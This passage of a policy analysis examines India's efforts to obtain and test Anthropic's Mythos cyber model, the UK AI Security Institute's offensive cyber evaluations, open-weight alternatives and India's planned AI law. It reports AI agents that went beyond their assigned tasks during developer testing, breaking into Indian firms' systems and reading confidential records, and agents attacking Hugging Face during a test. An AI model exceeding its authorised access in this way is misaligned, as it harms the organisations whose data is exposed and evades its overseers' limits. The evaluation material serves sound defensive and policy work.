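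The delay made the access India wanted less valuable. The Takshashila researchers had stressed in the spring that access had to come early, before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. Ordinary customers had been able to search code with Fable 5.1 since September, so the access CERT-In gained in November mainly added the ability to do more attack-like work.

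### AI agents in Indian systems

While it waited, CERT-In had to deal with a different problem involving the same companies. On 15 October it issued a critical-rated advisory, CIAD-2026-0049, about AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) that had broken into Indian organisations. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that their models had reached live Indian systems during research and testing. The agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, some confidential or containing personal data.

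None of the organisations had noticed. CERT-In learned of these cases only because the developers found them in internal reviews and chose to report them.

The advisory also covered criminals who had used freely available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money. In that campaign, the time from the first break-in to the final damage fell from days to a few hours. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered another, larger attack within days. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) quotes CERT-In as saying that the agents in both kinds of incident found and used ordinary weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, faster and more thoroughly than human attackers.

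CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims, or say how many organisations were affected, as Financial Express notes in *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records*. A senior government official later told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). Most of the affected firms were in IT services and finance. One was a company in Noida, near Delhi, that had done back-office work for an American business. An agent reached it while working with information the American business had supplied.

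The official said the damage was limited because the developers caught the problem and warned the government in time. Neither company had responded when the newspaper published the story, so the names come from only one anonymous source. The names are still plausible because both companies have disclosed similar incidents elsewhere.

These incidents add another form of dependence. When they came from AI companies' tests, India relied on foreign developers to tell it about intrusions into its own firms. If a developer had missed the activity or kept quiet about it, CERT-In would probably not have known. CERT-In advised developers to use technical controls on the network to limit what an agent can reach, since instructions to the model were not enough.

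### What CERT-In received in November

On 3 November, sources in the IT ministry said that CERT-In had access to Mythos and would start experimenting with it. They expected the process to be slow and, according to Free Press Journal, said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem."

Most reports did not say which version of Mythos CERT-In had received. Singh wrote in an Indian Express study guide for civil-service candidates that it was Claude Mythos Preview. This is weak evidence, because the guide summarises earlier news coverage, and the newspaper's own report had described Preview as the model at the centre of Glasswing without saying that CERT-In had received that version. If Singh is right, the model India got in November was two versions behind Mythos 5.1, and American companies had been using it since April.

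In December, Outlook Business' *Facing AI-Powered Attackers, India's AI Labs Race* repeated the November news but added no test results. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Mythos has found anything for CERT-In that its other tools had missed.

### Having access and being able to use it

CERT-In spent half a year asking for Mythos, then gave it only small datasets because it was wary of sending sensitive data to someone else's servers. The tests take place in an isolated environment. According to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*, CERT-In has connected no outside devices to it. This is sensible after October, because an agent that strays will find nothing else to reach. But isolation does not hide Indian code from the supplier, because whatever CERT-In asks Mythos to examine still has to travel to the servers where Mythos runs. If someone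 broke into those servers, or the American government compelled Anthropic to hand over the data, the intruder or the government would learn how to attack any bank that had let CERT-In scan its payments code.

CERT-In has a particular reason to worry about the American government. In June the Financial Times reported, according to The Indian Express, that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations and had engineers working inside the agency. The report doesn't show that the NSA sees customers' code, and Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. But a security agency also has to consider what a supplier could do, and the Indian government can't inspect the arrangement.

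Open-source software carries much less risk because anyone can already read it. CERT-In could send it to Mythos in bulk and disclose only which programs interest it. However, other Glasswing members have probably already scanned the most widely used open-source programs. Mythos could help India most with software that nobody else will check, such as the code behind its own payment and government systems, but CERT-In also has the most reason to keep that code within the country.

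A supplier gives a country access by letting it log in, but to use the model, the country also needs code that it is willing and allowed to send, engineers to check the findings, and owners who will install the fixes. The negotiations gave CERT-In a login. India controls most of the other conditions, but Anthropic sets the privacy terms.

A good first step is a small test in which CERT-In plants known flaws in harmless programs and compares how many Mythos finds with how many the other models it is testing find. Those models reportedly have 80–85% of Mythos's abilities. If they find nearly as many flaws, there is little reason to send sensitive code abroad. If Mythos finds far more, CERT-In has to decide whether finding the extra flaws justifies disclosing the code. Delay is also risky, since attackers can look for the same flaws in the meantime, and by the spring it would be hard to justify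 still testing on harmless data.

### OpenAI's models as an alternative

A second supplier could improve India's position, but OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools to selected users. It is unclear whether India has access to them. The November accounts of CERT-In's tests name only Mythos.

OpenAI's privacy terms may suit CERT-In better. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began testing in August. The system looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the customer's prompts or the answers. Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control, or let OpenAI store it encrypted while they hold the keys.

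If this works as OpenAI describes, it would deal with much of the worry about stored code. But the model would still have to process the code, and CERT-In would still rely on OpenAI's account of its own system.

### What India can bargain with

India hosts more than 2,100 global capability centres, which are offices that foreign companies run for their own software, finance and research work. The Takshashila researchers proposed using them as leverage. They argued that many of the centres belong to Glasswing members, which therefore have an interest in keeping India secure. If attackers shut down Bengaluru's electricity supply, the centres there would stop working, and the services they provide to customers in Southeast Asia and Europe might stop too.

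This gives American companies a reason to lobby for India, but their lobbying may achieve little. Companies in Glasswing can already use Mythos to protect their own Indian offices. If they worry about the local power supply, they can ask Anthropic to admit the power company without involving CERT-In. India also can't credibly threaten the centres, because it wants them to stay and grow, and any harm to them would mean fewer Indian jobs. Anthropic, rather than the companies that own the centres, decides who gets Mythos, and the American government can object.

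The size of its market gives India some leverage over Anthropic but little over the US government. Anthropic was preparing to go public in 2026 and had strong reason to protect its Indian sales, especially since businesses that leave may be slow to return. But most of its Indian business customers use ordinary Claude models, so Anthropic can keep them without giving a government agency access to its most restricted model.

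India got into the June expansion although it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its bargaining may have helped. But India has 1.4 billion people and many systems whose failure would affect 100 million of them, so some Indian organisations would probably have met Anthropic's test anyway.

The Takshashila researchers also suggested that India ask its partners to share software flaws found by AI, through its technology agreements and the Quad, its grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia. This may be easier to achieve, and it would let India benefit from other countries' access without sending its own code to anyone. India would learn nothing about software that only it uses, and a government that runs offensive operations has a motive to keep some flaws secret. But early warning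 of flaws in common operating systems would help nearly every Indian organisation, and India could share its own findings in return.

### The demand for trusted-partner status

Some Indian experts want access to be governed by rules rather than granted case by case. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Financial Express in July that India should seek the treatment that American allies get, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners, rather than settle for access at someone else's discretion. The framework could build on Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, proposed published tiers of eligibility, because otherwise the United States could use AI access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

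Rules for access would make planning easier. A bank deciding whether to build its security checks around Mythos would like to know what could end its access. But the June order made no exception for America's allies, and when Lutnick eased it, he did so for named organisations rather than for allied countries.

A framework between governments would also leave Anthropic free to choose its customers. Even if the United States promised never to block sales to India, Anthropic could still turn CERT-In down or offer it terms it can't accept. Published tiers might place India below US treaty allies, which would make permanent a disadvantage that India can now negotiate around.

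India's fallback plans may also weaken its claim to trusted status. Indian companies have been looking at Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen as protection against an American cut-off, but Bindra warned that Washington might read widespread use of them as a geopolitical signal.

The written terms would matter more than the title. For example, ninety days' notice before any suspension would give CERT-In time to move its work to another model and compare the results. India would need that promise from both Anthropic and the American government, since either can end the access. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated the events of June as an emergency.

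## The ability to test a model independently

Now that CERT-In has access to Mythos, it needs to know how good the model is and whether another would do nearly as well. Anthropic can answer both questions, but it also sells the model. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

Using a model gives only a rough idea of its quality. If CERT-In asks Mythos to search a government portal and the model reports no flaws, either the portal has none or the model missed them. An evaluator avoids this ambiguity by giving the model a program whose flaws are already known.

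Evaluating an AI model costs far less than building one. A country can test models it could not train, just as a country with no car industry can crash-test imported cars. But a crash-test laboratory can buy the car it needs, while the owner of a hosted model decides whether testers get access before release and whether they get a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

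Britain is the best example of a country that can test a model independently. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* recounts that people disagreed in April about how far to believe Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, and that governments wanted independent verification. The British government's AI Security Institute could provide this because it had early access to the model.

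### How the institute runs a cyber evaluation

The institute starts with "capture the flag" challenges, a format that security professionals also use in competitions. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model passes if it breaks in and returns the text. Because the answer is known, a computer can mark the result. The institute has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.

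Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. The full attack takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

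*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a test setup with a network of virtual machines. The model works through an agent program that lets it run a command, read the result and choose what to do next. It also has Kali Linux, a standard collection of attack tools.

A test network like this needs to be thoroughly isolated so that the agents being tested can't attack outside systems. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the agents that CERT-In described in October had similarly strayed into Indian companies' systems.

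The institute then limits how many tokens the model can use in each attempt. It allowed up to 50 million for the harder flag challenges and 100 million for the network. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit, so it could probably have done better with more. A tester who sets a lower limit to save money will underestimate the model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's July warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

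At Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if they were all input and $12,500 if they were all output. Ten attempts at the network, each using 100 million tokens, would therefore cost at most $125,000 in model fees. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a government. Paying skilled people to build the networks and interpret the results would probably cost more.

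The institute then repeats the test, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. That is still a small number, since three successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

Finally, the institute counts the steps the model completed on each attempt. If it recorded only success or failure, a model that got stuck at the start would score the same as one that nearly finished.

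### What the institute found

Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

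Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview.

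The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was stronger, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence.

Confusion between the two versions contributed to the public argument about Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the earlier version of Mythos. Many of the tests were also too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. CERT-In should therefore record which version of Mythos it has and repeat its tests whenever Anthropic changes the model.

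Tests also become obsolete as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest flag challenges, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, even when the institute limited it to 2.5 million tokens. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can't show which is best. In February the institute estimated that the length of the challenges leading models could solve 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend. A country that builds a good set of tests but doesn't update it will probably find it useless within a year or two.

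### Undefended networks

The AI Security Institute concluded from these results only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside. The model starts with access to the simulated networks, which have no security staff on watch and no software to detect and block intruders, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show that it could break into a well-run bank. The institute is now building networks with active defences.

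That limited conclusion should still worry India, because a test without defenders is fairly realistic for firms like those that failed to notice the stray agents.

CERT-In most needs to know whether a model can find unknown flaws in the code behind a payments system without overwhelming engineers with false alarms. The institute's tests instead measure whether a model can exploit, in sequence, weaknesses that the institute built into its networks. A model might do well at one task and poorly at the other, so India can't choose a model from the British scores alone.

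### Money, access and legal power in Britain

Britain's institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. It received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, while its American counterpart gets $10 million. The British budget is roughly Rs 800 crore a year, or about 8% of the IndiaAI Mission's total outlay. An Indian institute would need much less at first, because it could pay lower salaries and begin with cybersecurity alone.

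The British government added £120 million in its 2026 Budget for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It separately funded a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and a new £40 million unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. The institute can therefore concentrate on testing models. In India, CERT-In already searches systems for flaws and handles incidents, and it could easily end up testing models as well.

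The institute's access to models is harder to copy than its budget. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. But Anthropic had no legal duty to provide that access. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said that British rules apply to AI systems when people use them, with some voluntary requirements on top. A developer can legally refuse to let the institute test an unreleased model, although it must obey the rules on illegal content once the model is in use.

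Testing a model doesn't give the institute control over it either. In the same debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that pre-release testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example is a little unfair to the institute, which focuses on the most serious risks, such as those to national security. But it shows that a test protects the public only if the developer acts on the result or someone can force it to. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government said in October it was examining stronger legal protections.

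Britain can evaluate American models very well, but it still needs American goodwill to get them early. Developers cooperate for now because they get expert testing, and because customers and officials trust a government's findings more than a company's own claims. A developer could change its mind after an embarrassing result, and the American government could also intervene. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for the British government's testers. WAM reported that the institute began evaluating the newest models in October after working with both the developers and the US government.

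### India's AI Safety Institute

India announced a similar institute in January 2025 but apparently hasn't formally set it up. MeitY said the AI Safety Institute would operate under the IndiaAI Mission, in a hub-and-spoke structure linking the ministry to companies and research institutions around the country. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026.

On 7 October, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the institute had yet to be formally constituted. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) also reports him saying that 13 projects were already in place under Safe and Trusted AI, the mission's AI safety component, and that the mission intended to add more once the institute formally existed. There has been no public sign since then that the government has constituted the institute.

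The hub-and-spoke design suits research, because much of the expertise is in universities and the 13 projects can continue without a hub. It suits pre-release testing less well, because someone has to sign the agreement with the developer, keep the test answers secret and guarantee that an unreleased model will not leak. A developer is far more likely to trust one secure laboratory with this than a dozen project teams spread across the country.

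Rudra Chaudhuri, of the policy initiative Global Innovation Square, wrote in Hindustan Times on 1 October that no Indian body is dedicated solely to testing the models released to Indian users, including models made in India. He added that the armed forces also need independent testing, because they shouldn't have to rely on a seller's word about a system that may one day inform decisions to use force.

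Chaudhuri wants India to treat the institute as seriously as it treated its atomic energy commission and space agency. He is right about the gap, but the comparison makes the task sound bigger than it is. A useful cyber-testing team needs at most a few dozen good engineers to start, and waiting until the government can found another space agency may delay the work for a long time.

### Does India have its own benchmarks?

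A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks for comparing models. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, said at the same October event that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". He also said no scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

Chaudhuri's account partly supports Vatsa's claim. A week earlier, Chaudhuri wrote that work on "India-first" benchmarks was under way, which suggests that the planned national tests were unfinished. But the claim's accuracy depends on what Vatsa counts as a safety test. "Not a single" may well be too strong if tests for caste or religious bias in Indian languages qualify, but it is more plausible if he meant tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, which the British institute concentrates on.

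India can use many security research tests without making its own versions. For example, a memory error in a web browser is the same in Delhi as in London, so a model's ability to exploit it does not depend on the country.

Indian tests would add the most where the software or the language is Indian. CERT-In could collect programs from Indian banks and government portals whose serious flaws have since been fixed, and measure how many of those flaws each model finds. It would have to keep the collection private, because a model trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. But testing a hosted model such as Mythos would mean sending the programs to the developer's servers. CERT-In could reserve some programs for models it runs itself and regularly replace the others.

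Language matters more for safeguards. A model that refuses to help with an attack when asked in English might help when asked in Tamil or a mixture of Hindi and English. British and American testers are less likely than Indian ones to check this thoroughly.

### The planned AI law

India has no law that requires anyone to test a model before release. The closest measure was a March 2024 MeitY advisory, which asked companies to offer untested or unreliable models to Indian users only with a suitable label, according to a Hindi report by the news site The Indian Awaaz. Such a label warns users but doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model.

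The government long saw no need for a separate AI law. MeitY's guidelines of November 2025 preferred amendments to existing laws, and IT secretary Krishnan said the following month that he planned nothing more. In March 2026, however, a parliamentary committee urged the government to explore a comprehensive law, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law*. On 3 July, three days after the United States lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, Krishnan said the time for separate legislation had probably come, according to Business Standard's *Govt to soon start work on new legal framework for AI* (2026).

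IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but it had not come out by 6 December. MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The explanation is understandable given the past year's events, but the models will keep changing, so waiting for them to settle would delay the paper indefinitely.

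Nobody in government has said whether the law would require testing before release. Vaishnaw spoke about it again on 23 October but gave no details of its scope, regulator or penalties. According to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, his remarks suggested a law aimed at harms rather than a licensing system. He said people must have some way of stopping AI systems that go out of control, but he didn't explain who would stop them.

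Other statements also make a general testing requirement look unlikely. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reported that Vaishnaw expects industry to do most of the regulating. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* quotes an unnamed ministry official who said in early November that sector regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India, should go ahead with their own rules. According to the official, these regulators can be strict with critical systems, whereas strict rules from MeitY would affect everyone.

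Sectoral rules could still lead to much testing. The telecom regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October would hold phone companies directly accountable when the AI they use goes wrong, even if they bought it from someone else. A company with that liability would have a strong reason to demand test results before signing a contract. Sectoral rules would cover models that run networks or banks, but not a general chatbot that a criminal uses to attack them.

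A law requiring developers to submit every model for testing would close that gap in principle, but it would be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer. India could keep an untested model off its market, but Indian defenders would then lose access to it while attackers in other countries kept theirs.

A simpler option is to require an independent test of the models the government itself uses. The government plans to draw up an approved list of AI models for official use, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, and it could make the test a condition of getting on the list. This probably wouldn't need a new law. Developers would have a commercial reason to cooperate, and if one refused, the country would lose less than it would from a ban.

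### Who would carry out the tests?

India has several bodies that could do part of the work any testing requirement would involve. In April the government created a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to assess emerging AI capabilities and identify risks. The IT ministry's secretary heads it, and its members include B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and representatives of industry bodies such as NASSCOM, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. The committee is well placed to advise ministers on a test report, but someone else would have to produce it.

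CERT-In has the most relevant practical experience. It offers AI-assisted searches, run in an isolated environment, for vulnerabilities in public-facing systems. In June and July it also held ten exercises on AI-driven attacks for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, as Asianet Newsable's *Govt aware of AI-enabled cyber threats, taking steps* reports. This work tests Indian systems and staff rather than AI models. Testing models would use many of the same skills but take engineers away from handling incidents.

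If the government leaves testing to industry, developers will mostly evaluate their own models. Their results are useful, and Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview held up fairly well when the British institute ran its own tests. But nobody could have known that in April without an outside check.

India could also rely on the free results published by Britain's AI Security Institute. For a broad question, such as whether a new model makes attacks on weakly defended companies easier, they are probably good enough. But India would have no say in which models the institute tests or how soon it publishes, and it would learn little about Indian software.

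The organisation that tests Indian models should be independent of those who fund them. MeitY supports BharatGen and Sarvam AI and would also oversee the AI Safety Institute. Its officials might be uncomfortable publishing a test in which a model the ministry funded came last. According to Computer Weekly, Britain's government has said that its institute will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. India could do something similar, or at least let its institute publish results without the ministry's approval.

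This work can begin before the new law is in place or the institute is formally established. A few CERT-In engineers and one or two university groups could start with open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission. They would make their early mistakes on these models rather than on ones a company had entrusted to them. When they asked Anthropic or OpenAI for early access, they could then offer to test whether the models' safeguards hold up in Tamil. That would be harder to do in London, where the companies can already have their models' hacking skills tested.

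## Open-weight models as a substitute

CERT-In doesn't need anyone's permission to use an open-weight model for its everyday work, and it was doing so months before it had Mythos. It can also run one on servers with no internet connection. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they are weaker than Mythos. The size of the gap is disputed, and the figures in the Indian press are less reliable than they appear.

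### What a local copy protects against

An open-weight model already installed in an Indian data centre would keep running if the US government repeated its June order or the Chinese government issued one of its own. The developer also can't change the installed model, a benefit noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A bank can therefore keep using the version it has tested.

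An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also keeps its code in the country. This may matter more to CERT-In than protection from a cut-off, because worry about other people's servers has kept its Mythos experiments small. Sharma reports in *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* that IT secretary Krishnan sees cybersecurity uses for small models on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to any outside network. An agency loses this protection if it uses an open-weight model through the developer's website. DeepSeek's hosted service, for example, is very cheap, but using it would send the code to a Chinese company.

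A local copy of an open-weight model doesn't guarantee access to later versions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, but it could withhold the weights of a later model. CERT-In's copy of Kimi K3 would work as well as before, while attackers moved on to better models. This would be much less disruptive than the loss in June, because India would have months rather than hours to find a replacement.

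The servers also need imported chips. *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (TechRepublic, 2026) notes that India's most advanced AI projects still depend heavily on foreign suppliers of chips, networking equipment and software. But chips already in an Indian data centre would normally keep working after a supplier stopped selling new ones, so an embargo would mainly limit how much computing capacity India could add.

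### Where "60–70%" came from

Krishnan gave this figure in early July at a Confederation of Indian Industry cybersecurity summit. Financial Express quotes him as saying that India could test critical code with other models that were "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". But the news agency IANS, in a report carried by Prokerala, paraphrased him, apparently from the same speech, as saying that existing models could do 60–70% of the testing.

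These claims can differ greatly. If most government software has simple flaws, a model much weaker than Mythos could do nearly all of the testing. A model could also do 70% of the testing but miss the few flaws that would let an attacker empty a bank's accounts. The direct quotation is better evidence of what Krishnan said, but it is harder to interpret because he didn't say what he was measuring.

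On 13 July IANS reported the figure again, this time as an estimate of the models' capabilities. Its *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* doesn't say who made the estimate or how. Krishnan called CERT-In's work with the substitutes a "dry run" for Mythos. CERT-In did not yet have Mythos, so it could hardly have run the models side by side. It might have compared published scores, but no official has publicly named a test, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

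The same numbers appeared later in a forecast by Abhishek Upperwal, founder of the Indian company Soket AI Labs, of how Indian models would initially compare with frontier systems in cybersecurity. Outlook Business' *India's AI Labs Race To Build A Sovereign Cyber Shield* quotes him as saying, "I think we can hit 60-70%." His forecast is not evidence for Krishnan's estimate of the models available in July. The IndiaAI Mission led Soket's $27 million funding round and on 3 November announced the company's first large model, EKA-1, according to Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026). Soket has since published the model's weights.

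After CERT-In gained access to Mythos, Aaj Tak reported a higher figure, saying that the other models the agency was testing had 80–85% of Mythos's capabilities. The article drew on a report by the news site Moneycontrol and named no test. CERT-In could by then compare the models directly, but it had barely started using Mythos. The substitutes had probably improved since July, because Kimi K3 came out in between. However, the rise from 60–70% to 80–85% can't be treated as measured progress, because neither figure has a published measurement behind it.

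### How far behind the open models are

AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. It tests an open-weight model, finds the closed models that did about as well, and counts the time between their releases. In July it reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

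On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new, so "4 to 7 months" slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

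AISI separately estimated in February that the length of cyber task leading models can do doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model that is L months behind can do tasks shorter by a factor of roughly 2^(L/4.7), which is about 1.8 for a 4-month lag and 2.8 for a 7-month lag. If the best closed model can handle a ten-hour task, the open model can handle one of about 5.5 hours if it is 4 months behind, or 3.6 hours if it is 7 months behind.

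Measured by task length, the open models had 36–55% of the leading models' ability. To reach the official figure of 60–70%, they would have to be only about 2.4 to 3.5 months behind. The official figure therefore looks somewhat high, though task length is only one measure of ability.

The doubling time is the least certain part of this calculation. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the February trend. If the true doubling time were three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times shorter. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would mean tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter.

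A bigger problem with applying the result to Mythos is that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models that came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open model four months behind the frontier in July should have been about as good as a model from March, the month before Mythos came out.

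A later evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), compared Kimi K3 directly with the strongest American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards taking full control of the program. The table also uses the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The last column is calculated by division.

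| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 as a share of the US result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |

Depending on the measure, Kimi K3's capability can be put at 60%, 42% or 0% of that of the best American models. The comparison also depends on the version of the American model. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, so Kimi K3 completed 77% as many and GLM-5.2 half as many. Step counts overstate the weaker model's capability, because an intruder who stops at step 17 hasn't stolen anything. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

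Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was far more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

For an Indian company without vetted access, the practical difference may be smaller than the table suggests. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3 attempted everything the testers asked. A defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous might get more help from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses.

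The open models were also cheaper. AISI calculated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. CERT-In could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But these figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for their hosted services. The cost of running an open model on an Indian server would depend on the hardware and how much of the time it was in use.

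### What the rest of the system adds

None of these tests measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in a bank's code. The results would also depend on the software around the model, which chooses the code to examine, checks the model's reports of flaws and discards the false ones. If that software is good, it may make up for much of a model's weakness.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, provides some evidence for this. In the final in August 2025, eight months before Mythos, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it crashes. DARPA reported that together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found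 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Four of the teams released their code immediately and the rest were due to follow, so an Indian agency can start from working systems for free. But the teams relied heavily on hosted models from American companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave them credits. India would have to replace those models with an open-weight one and measure how much worse the system performed.

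Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* makes the strongest claim for small models. Fort works for AISLE, which builds flaw-finding systems and so has a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. He took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

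The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder to identify. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, identified it in full. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models knew where to look, while Mythos had to search a whole operating system. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* made the same objection, contrasting a needle in a haystack with a "needle with two pieces of straw". Fort accepts that his tests don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws unaided. He replies that a well-designed system can narrow the search first, which is plausible, but he didn't test it with these models.

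AISLE's record is better evidence. Its system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The system used a range of models, and Anthropic's were not consistently the best. But because Anthropic's were included, the record doesn't show what a system could do with open-weight models alone.

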